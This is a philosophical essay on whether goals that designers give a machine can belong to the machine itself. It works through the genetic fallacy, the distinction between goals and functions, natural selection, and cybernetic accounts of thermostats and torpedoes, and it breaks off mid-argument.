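# Where a purpose comes from and whose purpose it is: what history shows about goal-directedness

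## The inference from a purpose's origin to its owner, and the terms it needs

Teleology means both having ends, purposes, goals or functions and explaining things by appeal to them. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. McDonough (2020), in the *Introduction* to the collection *Teleology: A History*, describes the central idea as some things happening or existing for the sake of others, such as hippos lying in mud to cool themselves and lions having teeth for tearing flesh. People talk about made things in the same way, saying that a dishwasher is for washing dishes or that a chess program is trying to win. But someone always has reasons for building these things, and many people think this settles whose purpose it is. They argue that a machine has no goals of its own because its designers gave it whatever goals it seems to have.

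Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. This system behaves as if it had the goal G.
2. It behaves that way because its maker wanted G.
3. So G is the maker's goal and not the system's.

The conclusion's first claim, that G is a goal of the maker, follows from step 2. Its second claim, that G is not a goal of the system, does not follow from the earlier steps, because the maker and the system might both have G as a goal. For example, a violin teacher who wants her pupil to master a hard sonata may lead the pupil to want it too, and then both have that aim. To reach step 3, the argument needs a further premise, the exclusion premise: a goal that someone else put into a system cannot be the system's own.

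The violin pupil is a counterexample to the claim as it stands. A defender can narrow the claim by pointing out that the pupil had likes and dislikes before the teacher arrived, and could have weighed the sonata against them and refused, whereas a machine had nothing before its makers started. Perhaps a goal fails to be a thing's own only when everything else about the thing also came from its makers, including whatever it might have used to judge the goal. That may be right, but it is a substantial thesis about ownership, and the fact that the maker wanted G does not support it.

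The narrower premise is not obvious either, and it needs support. In *Design and Teleology*, Koons describes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's view that natural things have their purposes in themselves, and that a creator gave unintelligent things theirs. On that view, a thing's purpose belongs to it even though the thing owes its whole nature to someone else. Koons treats the creator as the best explanation of such purposes, not as part of their definition, so he sees no contradiction in a thing having a purpose of its own without a designer. Even a reader who rejects the theology can see that a purpose given to a thing is not plainly prevented from being the thing's own.

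People also deny goals to machines for reasons unrelated to their makers. They may think a particular device is too simple, or that observers read goals into it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes the second possibility seriously even for living things. A tadpole turning into a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its natal stream work in quite different ways, and Okasha suggests that they may have in common only the reaction they provoke in us. If so, there is no goal in the system for anyone to own. But the same would be true of a system that nobody had made, so step 2 would not be needed. Objections of this kind challenge step 1 and don't depend on the argument from origin.

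### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the error of judging what a thing is by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, when writers used it for confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with how the theory arose. Philosophers now mostly apply the term to beliefs. For example, if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true however the believer came to hold it, whether by looking, through an overactive imagination or after a blow to the head. A wider use covers confusing the origins of anything with its nature, and the argument about goals would fall under that use.

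Inferring a purpose's owner from its origin is an instance of the genetic fallacy only if the inference is a mistake. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, points out that such inferences are fallacious only when the facts about origins are irrelevant, and gives cases where they are relevant. A decision in a democracy may be legitimate because a democratic procedure produced it. Catholic clerics trace their spiritual authority through an unbroken line of popes and bishops back to the Apostles, so a break in the line would undermine that authority. Reasoning from history to a property is sound when the property's definition includes that history.

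Origins can also be evidence. Klement gives the example of a belief formed by looking at a medium-sized object, in daylight, from a few feet away, with good eyes. Beliefs formed that way are nearly always true, so the origin is a good reason to accept the belief. Klement notes that it is harder to use a belief's origin to show that the belief is false. If a person got a belief from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions, then the belief had no support, but it could still easily be true, because the toy is right half the time. An origin shows that a belief is probably false only if it is a process that tends to produce false beliefs.

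The argument about goals is also negative, since it goes from what a maker wanted to the absence of a goal in the thing made. A competent engineer who sets out to build something that pursues G is surely more likely than chance to succeed, so the maker's wishes cannot be evidence for that absence. The argument has to claim instead that the past helps define what it is to have a goal of one's own, as it helps define democratic legitimacy.

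That claim could be true. Calling the argument a "genetic fallacy" does not refute it because, as Queloz observes, the relevance of a fact about origins is often what is in dispute. Whether the inference is an error depends on the property, so we have to consider each property separately. The word "purpose" is too loose for that because it covers at least two properties.

### Goals and functions

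A system is goal-directed when it behaves so as to reach or keep some outcome, and that outcome is its goal. Theories differ on what goal-directedness requires. According to the system-property theory, it requires only the right organisation and behaviour in the present, whatever the system's origin. A function is what a thing or part is for, and something like a coat hook can have a function without pursuing a goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

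Functions and goals also tend to belong to different things. In biology, parts and traits have functions, while the goal of a piece of behaviour is usually also a goal of the whole animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer places, then that is the swallow's goal in flying south. A statement about the function of a part or trait can't always be turned into one about the whole animal in this way. The two ideas are still closely connected. Tugby's *Teleology* defends a theory on which something performs a function exactly when it contributes to a goal of some system. Both can also exist without being fulfilled. A knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and a salmon can head for its natal stream after the stream has dried up.

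When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, they are often the same. In Okasha's example of a bird that dances to attract mates, it makes practically no difference whether one calls attracting them the dance's function or its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave an example where the two differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial light can establish that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, which Wright called the goal of the behaviour. He took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha retells the example but corrects the biology. Oxygen is unlikely to be the reason, and the leading hypothesis is that moving up and down helps plankton avoid predators, with light as the main cue they respond to.

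Wright's distinction still holds after the correction. The goal is steady light, and the function is something correlated with steady light, probably safety from predators. Plankton in a tank with a lamp and no predators should still adjust their depth to the lamp. We can identify their goal from how they respond now, but on the usual account in biology, the behaviour's function depends on what it did for their ancestors. This account is an instance of the etiological theory, the view that a thing's function depends on the history that explains why it is there.

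Okasha puts one limit on the example. Wright thought that a function could also be a further consequence of reaching the goal. Let a behaviour *b* bring about its goal *g*, and let *g* bring about some benefit *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal survive, then *g* does too, by producing *c*. Calling *c* "the" function is therefore partly a matter of convention. One could equally choose *g*, and then the goal and the function would be the same. The two clearly differ when the animal tracks one thing but benefits from another that usually goes with it, as with light and predators.

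A discovery about something's past may settle what its function is without settling what goals it pursues. An argument from origins that holds for functions therefore need not hold for goals.

### Source, subject and beneficiary

A woman asks her son to water the tomatoes of a neighbour who is in hospital. He agrees. When he finds the neighbour's outside tap shut off, he fills a bucket at home and carries it over.

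The mother is the source of her son's goal, meaning whatever in the past explains why he has it. The son is its subject, the one who has the goal and looks for a bucket. The neighbour is the beneficiary, who gains when the son reaches it. Nobody would conclude that the boy had no goal because watering the tomatoes was his mother's idea, or because the tomatoes were not his. Who set the goal does matter for other things. If he had killed the plants by overwatering them exactly as she instructed, the neighbour would have complained to the mother.

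People use the word "own" for all three roles, which makes them easy to confuse. "It was my own idea" is about source, "for your own good" is about beneficiary, and "she has her own aims" is usually about subject. In the argument about machines, step 2 is about source and step 3 is about subject, and without the exclusion premise only the word "own" connects them. A companion argument, that the machine has no goals of its own because its users get all the benefit, has the same gap between beneficiary and subject.

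The source of a purpose need not be a person. It can be natural selection, a training process or, in a case Okasha describes, a parasite. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep likelier to eat the ant, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The fluke is both the source of the climbing and its beneficiary, but the ant does the climbing. Okasha says only that it is *as if* the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals at once. To determine more firmly whether reaching the top is one of the ant's goals, somebody would have to look at how the infected ant behaves when a blade bends or breaks, and at what is going on inside it. Knowing that the fluke causes the climbing and benefits from it would not settle the question.

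### What history causes and what it constitutes

An object's history can play a causal or a constitutive role in why it has a property. The role is causal if the history produced the property but the property could have arisen another way. A knife is sharp because someone ground it, but an edge of the same shape would cut equally well if it had formed by accident. The role is constitutive if having that history is part of what it is to have the property. Being issued by the central bank is part of what makes a banknote genuine, so even a forger's perfect copy would be a forgery.

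We can tell whether history's role in a property is causal or constitutive by asking whether an exact copy of the thing, with a different past, would still have the property. A copy of a sharp knife would also be sharp, so history's role in sharpness is causal. Its role in a note's genuineness is constitutive, because an exact copy of a genuine note would not be genuine.

The test works only if the surroundings stay the same, because a function can depend on other people without depending on the past. McDonough has a box at home that once held shoes and now has the function of storing his son's Legos. An exact copy on a shop shelf does not have that function, but it would if the boy kept his Legos in it, whatever its past.

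The test also does not settle the question by itself, because people who hold different theories will answer it differently. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a thing's "proper function" by its history and not merely by its present properties or dispositions, so for her a copy may lack a function that the original has. A supporter of the system-property theory will say that a copy has every goal the original has. The test is useful because each side has to explain what it thinks the past contributes.

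Suppose a machine pursues G because its makers wanted G, and an exact copy of it comes together by accident. Nobody put a goal into the copy, so the exclusion premise does not apply to it, and the copy may have G as its own. The two machines are alike in every part and would do the same things in the same circumstances, yet the copy can have a goal of its own that the original lacks, only because the original's makers wanted G. A defender of the premise can accept this odd result without contradiction, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their origin. Or the defender can say that neither machine has a goal of its own, but then the reason must be something the machines share, and whether they had makers is no longer relevant.

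Theories that define a thing's function by its history give the exclusion premise less support than one might expect. Allen and Bekoff's *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* defines the function of a biological trait as an effect that helped preserve the trait in ancestral populations, without appeal to a conscious designer's motives. For Allen and Bekoff, one function of a dog's paws is to scratch fleas, although paws are not specially adapted for scratching. On this account, history gives a thing its function. The exclusion premise needs a separate argument because it is about a history that deprives a thing of a goal it would otherwise have.

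### Intrinsic, extrinsic and "external"

Philosophers call a thing's teleology extrinsic when the thing has its purpose only because someone else confers it, and intrinsic when the purpose belongs to the thing itself. In McDonough's example, a Lego box has an extrinsic purpose, while his son, who goes to the bedroom in order to play with the Legos, has an intrinsic one. Koons likewise contrasts a dishwasher, whose purpose depends on what its designer and users intend, with a human action, whose aim lies in the person's own intention. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) describes how the long debate about the purposes of living things has centered on a similar contrast between artifacts, which derive their purpose from outside, and organisms, which appear to have it intrinsically. People who say that machines have only derived purposes, which they have through the minds of their makers or users,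 are classing machines with the artifacts.

To call a purpose extrinsic is to make a claim about what it depends on, so a purpose that came from outside isn't necessarily extrinsic. As Koons presents Aquinas's view, natural purposes come from a creator but are intrinsic.

Writers use "external" both for where a purpose came from and for what guides a thing now. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use it in both ways. They start from Aristotle's contrast between natural things, which have an inner source of change, and artifacts, which owe their ends to the intentions of an artisan outside them. They then argue that everything goal-directed is directed from outside, but here they mean that a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field, steers it back when it strays. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give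 the example of a dung beetle that rolls its ball away from the pile at night, in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. The beetle uses the Milky Way to keep its course over rough ground.

Calling a machine's goals external could mean that people put them there, which is a claim about their source, or that the machine steers by signals from its surroundings, which is a claim about how it reaches them. A carpenter is external in the first sense, because she is outside the table she made and may have died long ago. The Milky Way is external in the second sense, because it guides the beetle as it rolls its dung away, but getting the dung away is still the beetle's goal.

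## A tall person: a property whose history does not define it

Suppose a girl is on course to stop growing at 168 cm. Her parents want her to be tall, so they find a doctor who will prescribe growth hormone, and after years of injections she reaches 175 cm. She is tall because her parents wanted her to be.

A gain of 7 cm is near the most the drug seems able to produce. Doctors give it to some children with idiopathic short stature, meaning they are unusually short for no known reason. Sotos and Tokar (2014), in *Growth hormone significantly increases the adult height of children*, put the usual gain in adult height at less than 4 cm, and mention gains of 7 to 8 cm in a few studies that used higher doses. At the usual doses these children are still short as adults, so the tall girl is imaginary, but the hormone does make children grow faster. *Recombinant growth hormone therapy for prepubertal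 children with idiopathic short stature* reports a one-year randomized trial of 70 Korean children, in which those on the hormone grew at 10.7 cm a year and the others at 5.7 cm.

The argument from origin, with her height in place of a machine's goal, runs:

1. This girl is tall.
2. She is tall because her parents wanted her to be tall.
3. So the tallness is her parents' and not hers.

Nobody would accept this. The height is hers, even if both her parents are short. Anyone can measure her at 175 cm without asking what her parents wanted. If her parents had lied about the injections, people would be wrong about why she is tall but would still know her height.

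The argument seems more plausible for goals than for height because wanting something is already a way of having a goal. An engineer who wants a machine to pursue G has G as a goal herself, so the goal could be hers instead of the machine's. The girl's parents wanted her to be tall but weren't tall themselves, so the height can only belong to the girl. But the fact that the engineer has the goal doesn't show that the machine lacks it.

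A thing's height is its own even if everything else about it also came from its makers. Everything about the Eiffel Tower came from the people who designed and built it, but the tower itself is 330 meters tall.

Height passes the duplicate test, because an exact copy of the girl that came together by accident would also be 175 cm. Whether the copy was tall would depend on the current heights of the people around it, not on its past. For a woman, 175 cm is tall in most places but ordinary on a professional volleyball team. Among the same people, the girl and her copy would be equally tall.

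### Sunburns, banknotes and grandchildren

Some properties do depend on the past. A man falls asleep on a beach and wakes with red, sore shoulders. An ultraviolet lamp leaves his twin's skin in exactly the same state. Only the man on the beach is sunburnt, because a sunburn is a burn that the sun caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives mosquito bites as a similar case. A mark made by a surgeon would not be a mosquito bite, even if nobody could tell the difference.

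The sunburn example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. Borgoni and Souza (2009), in *Davidson's Externalisms*, explain that Davidson thought mental states were partly like sunburn, since which thought someone has depends in part on what caused it outside the thinker. For that reason he denied that Swampman, an accidental copy of himself, would have thoughts. But he also pointed out that a sunburn is a condition of the sunburned person's skin, even though there could be no sunburn without the sun.

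Whether a property depends on history is a separate question from whose property it is. This matters for the argument about machines because, even if a certain past is part of what it is to have a goal, the goal can still belong to the machine that has that past.

A banknote also needs the right history to be genuine. Shops check notes under ultraviolet light, which reveals marks that forgers find hard to copy. A perfect forgery would have all of them, down to the serial number, but would still be a forgery because of where it came from. The lamp therefore gives evidence about a note's origin, but doesn't measure genuineness directly the way a rod measures height.

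Being someone's grandchild is similar. A DNA test can give good evidence that the girl is her grandmother's grandchild, and her accidental copy would get the same result. But the copy is nobody's grandchild, because the grandmother's daughter gave birth only to the girl.

Being sunburnt, unlike being a grandchild, depends on the present as well as the past. When the man's shoulders heal, he is no longer sunburnt, although he still spent that afternoon in the sun. The girl will be her grandmother's grandchild for as long as she lives. Goals can't be permanent in that way, because people give them up. Someone who once wanted to be a dentist and now doesn't care no longer has that goal. If goals depend on history at all, they must depend on it as sunburn does, requiring both a present condition and the right cause.

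Having a goal may be like being tall or like being sunburnt. If it is like being tall, a thing's past may explain why it has its goals, but an accidental copy would have them too. If it is like being sunburnt, the copy could behave identically and have no goals.

Neither answer supports the argument from origin. A machine's origin would rule out its having goals of its own only if having a goal of one's own were like being self-taught. A pianist who took lessons is not self-taught, however well she plays. Some people may mean something like this when they say that a machine has no goals "of its own". If they mean only that the machine did not come up with its goals by itself, they may well be right, but this only repeats that its makers supplied the goals and does not show that the machine doesn't have them.

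### Making someone tall and choosing someone tall

A person can also be "tall because somebody wanted a tall person" by being chosen for their height. A film director who needs palace guards may hire only tall extras. The guards in the film are tall because the director wanted tall guards, but the director has not made anyone taller.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew attention to this difference in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He imagined a classroom in which every pupil reads at a third-grade level. One explanation is that the school only lets children into the room if they read at that level. This explains why the room contains only such readers, but it doesn't explain why any one of them, say Sam, can read that well. To explain that, we would have to look at Sam's lessons and the books he had at home.

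We can work through the same point with heights. Suppose 1,000 men apply to be guards. Their average height is 178 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and their heights follow the usual bell curve. (The standard deviation measures how widely a group spreads around its average. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of the group are within one standard deviation of it.) The director takes only men above 190 cm. That limit is 12 cm above the average, which in standard deviations is

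*z* = (190 − 178) / 7 ≈ 1.71

About 4.3% of a bell curve lies more than 1.71 standard deviations above the average, so about 43 men get in. Their average height is

178 + 7 × *φ*(*z*) / 0.043 ≈ 193 cm

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the limit, about 0.092. The men in the room are on average 15 cm taller than the men who applied, and nobody has grown.

If the director had set the limit at 180 cm instead, about 390 men would have got in, with an average height of about 185 cm. The original 43 would all have been among them, and each would have been the same height as before. So the director's aim explains why everyone in the room is above 190 cm, but not why any one of them is. A guard who is 194 cm tall is that height because of his genes and what he ate as a child.

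The girl's case is different, because if her parents had not wanted her to be tall, she herself would have been 168 cm. "Why is she tall?" can mean "why is *she* tall and not shorter?" or "why is there a tall person here and not a shorter one?" The parents' wish explains the girl's own height, whereas the director's wish explains only why the guards are these men and not shorter ones.

The second step in the argument about machines, that a thing behaves as it does because someone wanted it to, has the same ambiguity, because a person can get a thing with the goal they wanted without having given it that goal. A farmer who wants the mice in her barn caught might adopt a shelter cat that already hunts. The barn then has a mouse-hunting cat because she wanted one, but the cat was hunting mice before she met it, so her wish is not even the source of its goal.

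### Natural selection and the traits of individuals

Sober used the classroom to argue that natural selection can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than other, shorter-necked ones, but can't explain why any particular giraffe has a long neck. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, clarifies that Sober was asking why this animal has the trait when the same animal might have lacked it, not why this animal exists when a different one without the trait might have existed instead.

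The philosopher Karen Neander objected that evolution is not much like a classroom door. A school sorts the children who turn up just once, but natural selection works repeatedly, and the survivors of each round are the parents of the next. A gardener who saves seed only from her tallest sunflowers each year may end up with sunflowers taller than any in her first bed. She is choosing among plants, as the director chose among men, but her choices also affect which plants she can choose from later.

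Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection*, which adapts some of Neander's terms, explains how this works for the eye. Suppose some animals have a set of genes, X, that needs one more mutation to produce an eye. At first X is rare. If X is useful for some other reason, selection makes it common, so the last mutation could happen in many more animals. To use made-up numbers, suppose one in every million offspring of X-carriers has the mutation. With 10 such offspring in each generation, an eye will take about 100,000 generations to appear on average. With a million, it will take one or two.

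In this way, selection can help explain why eyes exist at all, not just why they spread once they had appeared. Godfrey-Smith adds that this explanation works only for traits that need several changes. If a single mutation could produce a trait in any member of the population, selection would not make the trait more likely to arise.

Sober replied to Neander in 1995 with a restaurant analogy, which Birch (2012) quotes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Sober's sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert, and so why there is a dessert in front of him, but it doesn't explain why the dessert is cake and not ice cream. Similarly, selection may explain why an animal's parent survived to have offspring, and so why the animal exists, without explaining why it has one trait and not another.

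On this view, if the gardener had saved seed from her shortest sunflowers, this year's tallest plant would never have existed, rather than being shorter. Other plants would have grown in its place. Repeating the selection many times doesn't change that. The reply assumes, though, that a plant from different parents would have been a different plant. Many people find that natural, but it is a claim about identity that biology does not settle.

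Birch grants the assumption and attacks another part of the reasoning. Sober's side also assumes that selection helps to explain why an animal has one trait rather than another only if different selection would have given that same animal the other trait. Birch argues that this is too strict. Suppose a traveler in London can't get to Paris because there are leaves on the line at one end and the drivers are on strike at the other. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got her there, and neither would ending the strike alone. By the strict test, neither obstacle helps to explain why she is stuck, although obviously both do.

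Birch prefers to start from the most plausible story in which things turned out otherwise, and ask what would have had to be different. For a particular bat to have feathers instead of fur, there would have to have been different mutations. Selection would also have to have been different, because the intermediate animals would have died out under the selection that actually occurred. So past selection is part of why the bat has fur.

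Helgeson replies that Birch's method helps to choose the story but doesn't explain why the feathered animal at the end of it, after many generations of different ancestors, would be the same bat. Anyone who says that the bat might have had feathers must explain this. That seems right, and Sober's supporters likewise need to explain why it would be a different animal. Helgeson suggests that, on a more charitable reading, Sober's opponents are answering a different question from his, in which case the two sides don't really contradict each other.

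Sober and Neander disagree about whether selection explains why this giraffe has a long neck, but neither doubts that the neck is the giraffe's. The question of ownership therefore doesn't depend on which of them is right.

### Why goals are harder than heights

Height is an easy case because people agree on how to measure it, and the measurement has nothing to do with anyone's purposes. People do not agree on how to measure goals. A supporter of the system-property theory will say that the experiments with plankton and artificial light revealed one of the plankton's goals.

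Someone who thinks having a goal is like being sunburnt can accept everything the experimenters observed and still want to know how the plankton came to behave this way. Similarly, a close look at a man's red shoulders would not show whether he had been on a beach or under a lamp. More measurements of the plankton would not end the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what to measure.

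The girl's height refutes the general rule that a property can't be a thing's own if someone else gave the thing that property on purpose, but it doesn't show that goals are like heights. To show that, someone would have to say what it takes for a thing to have a goal and explain why the thing's past doesn't matter.

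## A thermostat and a homing torpedo: goals in machines that people designed

If goals are like heights, which we can measure even in strangers, we should be able to find out a machine's goal without asking who made it or why. Supporters of the system-property theory think we can do this by disturbing the machine and watching what it does next. If it keeps bringing about the same outcome however we push it off course, they conclude that this outcome is its goal.

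The theory came partly from wartime engineering. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and an intended one.

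### Negative feedback

A thermostat set to 20 °C controls the heater in a room. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as its temperature changes. When the strip cools to 19.5 °C it closes an electrical contact, which turns the heater on, and when it warms to 20.5 °C it opens the contact again. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and someone opens a window:

1. Cold air comes in and the room starts to cool faster.
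2. The strip cools with the room, and at 19.5 °C it turns the heater on.
3. The heater warms the room despite the open window.
4. The strip warms with the room, and at 20.5 °C it turns the heater off.
5. The room cools and the cycle starts again, but the heater now runs for more of each cycle than before.

A thermostat controls a heater by negative feedback. It is feedback because the heater's output, warmth, returns to the thermostat as input. It is negative because the response opposes the change, so cold starts the heating and warmth stops it. If an electrician wired the contact backwards, the feedback would be positive, and the heater would come on in a warm room and make it warmer.

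We can put made-up numbers on this. With the window shut, suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. At 20 °C it loses 100 × 15 = 1,500 watts, which a 4,000-watt heater can replace by running 37.5% of the time. Opening the window doubles the loss to 3,000 watts, so the heater has to run 75% of the time. If it had carried on at 37.5%, the room would have cooled until it was again losing only 1,500 watts:

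200 × (*T* − 5) = 1,500, so *T* = 12.5 °C

The feedback therefore keeps the room 7.5 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. But if people opened so many windows that the room lost 400 watts per degree, the room would fall to 15 °C even with the heater running all the time.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used negative feedback to define a kind of purpose that machines and animals could share. They called behaviour purposeful if someone could interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the animal or machine reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal affects what the animal or machine does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition,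 but a snake's strike at a frog does not, because it is over too quickly for the snake to correct it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejected the idea that all machines are purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock isn't working toward any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The paper called the homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". People designed both the clock and the torpedo for a purpose, so having a purposeful designer can't be what distinguishes them.

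Watches are another example. McShea and Babcock observe that an old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, whereas a modern watch that receives signals from a phone corrects itself. Both watchmakers wanted their watches to show the right time, but only the modern watch acts to get back to it.

### Nagel's analysis

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the idea more exact in his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*. He described a system by its state variables, the quantities that together fix its condition at a given moment. In the example of the room, one variable is the heat lost per degree and another is the heater's average output. The goal state, G, is a room temperature close to 20 °C. In outline, the system is directed at G if it meets these conditions:

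- Some changes in one variable would take the system out of G if nothing else changed.
- When such a change happens, another variable changes in a way that compensates, so the system stays in G or returns to it.
- This holds for a whole range of changes, not just one.
- The variables are independent, in that the value of one at a given moment doesn't by itself dictate the value of the other at that moment.

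When someone opened the window, the heat loss rose from 100 to 200 watts per degree, and the heater compensated by increasing its output from 1,500 to 3,000 watts. The heater and the window are independent because the heater could be on or off with the window open or shut. Nagel's conditions do not mention anyone's wishes, so an observer could check all of them without knowing that thermostats have makers.

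Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) sums up this tradition with two properties. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates when something happens that would otherwise prevent the outcome, at least for disturbances within a certain range. A falcon hunting over a field is plastic because it can set out for its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey runs. A thrown ball isn't persistent, because it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind.

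### The thermostat that holds 23

Suppose a factory makes a thermostat with a badly fitted strip. The dial is set to 20 °C, but the contact closes at 22.5 °C and opens at 23.5 °C. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer and the room returns to about 23 °C. If someone cools the room to exactly 20 °C, the heater comes on and stays on until the room reaches 23.5 °C. By every test in the previous section, this thermostat is directed at 23 °C, but its maker and its owner both wanted 20 °C.

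A designer's intention is therefore not enough to give a machine a particular goal. Tugby cites another case, from Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), in which a weapon's organisation makes it kill innocent people against its designer's intention. A torpedo that steers toward the loudest engine, for example, will steer toward a ferry that is louder than the warship.

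A person can aim at one temperature and get another. A woman who wants her greenhouse at 20 °C, but whose thermometer reads three degrees low, will keep it at 23. Her goal is still 20, and we can tell because she would turn the heating down if a friend lent her a better thermometer. The faulty thermostat isn't aiming at 20 in this way, since nothing in it would respond to a better thermometer's reading of 23. The number 20 appears only on the dial, where people read it. Holding 20 may still be the thermostat's function, as distinct from a goal, and that would explain why we call it faulty.

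The case is also a problem for the argument from origin, whose second step is that the machine pursues its goal because its maker wanted that goal. Nobody wanted 23 degrees, so if the thermostat has a goal, it can't really be the maker's.

Supporters of the system-property theory also deny that a designer's intention is necessary. In an abandoned house, a loose metal strip might fall across two bare wires so that it closes an old heater's circuit when the room is cold and bends away when it is warm. The room would stay near a temperature nobody had chosen. The theory implies that the strip and heater would be directed at that temperature, just as a thermostat is. This example is less persuasive than the faulty thermostat, because someone who thinks goals depend on history will deny that the accidental device has a goal.

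Tugby gives another reason why supporters of the theory can't define a machine's goals by its designer's intentions. They want to explain goals in terms of ordinary causes, but an intention is already directed at a goal, so the definition would explain one teleological notion with another. That is a good reason for them to avoid it, but it isn't a problem for anyone who thinks that purposes begin in minds and need no further explanation.

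### Taylor's objections, and the view that goals need minds

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained about the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used for the relation a thing reaches when it attains its goal, but never defined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation, so a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence would have attained a goal.

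Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a person, were steering the car.

Taylor answered that it makes all the difference, because a driver has a desire and a belief. On his account, people act with a purpose if they want something and act as they do because they believe that doing so will help bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also argued that we can't identify a lifeless thing's goal without implicitly bringing in human purposes, because we could otherwise count any state it ends up in as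 its goal.

Taylor was right about the definitions, but Nagel's conditions exclude Taylor's easier cases. The stone by the fence has no goal because it would not have found another way to the fence if a log had blocked its path. Nagel's conditions don't address Taylor's claim that purposes require beliefs and desires.

Later philosophers developed that claim. Andrew Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that the core idea of having a goal is wanting something, and that we extend it to machines and simple organisms because their inner states resemble desires in some ways. Lowell Nissen, in *Teleological Language in the Life Sciences* (1997), likewise explained teleological language in terms of intentions. On this kind of view, a driver has the goal of running the man down, but an automatic car has that goal only in an extended or metaphorical sense.

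Many people will find it plausible that having a goal requires a desire, since few think their thermostat wants anything. But this view does not support the argument from origin, because it makes a thing's goals depend on its own desires and not on where it came from. On this view, the thermostat has no desires and therefore no goal, and the same is true of the metal strip in the abandoned house, which nobody designed. If a machine did have desires, the view would give us no reason to deny it goals, even if its makers had put the desires there.

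### A marble in a bowl

The system-property theory also seems to give goals to too many things. A marble released anywhere inside a round bowl ends up at the bottom, and if you flick it up the side, it comes back. Its behavior is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say that reaching the bottom is the marble's goal.

Nagel raised the problem himself, and Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, describes his answer. A homing torpedo has separate mechanisms that can act independently, such as two jets, but a marble has nothing like that. For small displacements, gravity pushes a marble of weight *W* back toward the bottom of a bowl of radius *R* with a force of about

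*F* = *W* × *x* / *R*

where *x* is the marble's distance from the bottom. The distance therefore fixes the force, whereas a cold room does not fix what the heater does, because someone may have unplugged it.

Whether two quantities count as independent depends on which laws we take for granted. Nagel accepted this. He wrote that a pendulum is not goal-directed relative to Newton's physics, but might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. This is awkward for a theory that places goals in the system itself, because pendulums behaved the same way before and after Newton.

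Babcock prefers to accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only just. Suppose, he says, that scientists discovered a law that predicted the food-seeking of bacteria almost perfectly. The bacteria would seem less mysterious, but they would behave as before, so they would be no less goal-directed. He concludes that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that a thing has more of it the further it can stray from its course and still return. A falling rock has almost none, the marble has slightly more, and a torpedo has much more. McShea and Babcock add that things differ in how many layers of organisation they have and in how many goal-directed systems they run at once. A dung beetle, for example, steers by the sky while avoiding obstacles and regulating its own body.

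This makes goals look more like height, which comes in degrees. The idea of height is still meaningful even though a pebble has only a little of it. But if marbles have goals, saying that a machine has one tells us very little about it. Someone who says a machine "really has goals" usually means that it has a lot of whatever the marble has a little of, and they need to say how much.

### Goals that are never reached

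A system can have a goal that it never reaches, which is a problem for the system-property theory because the theory was supposed to identify a system's goal by the outcome it keeps reaching. The 1943 paper describes a machine that steers toward a moving light but overshoots, then overcorrects, swinging further each time until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

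The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this to raise a harder problem. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Nothing the cat has done shows that it is after a mouse and not, say, a bird. If we no longer require that the goal be reached, too many things could count as the goal.
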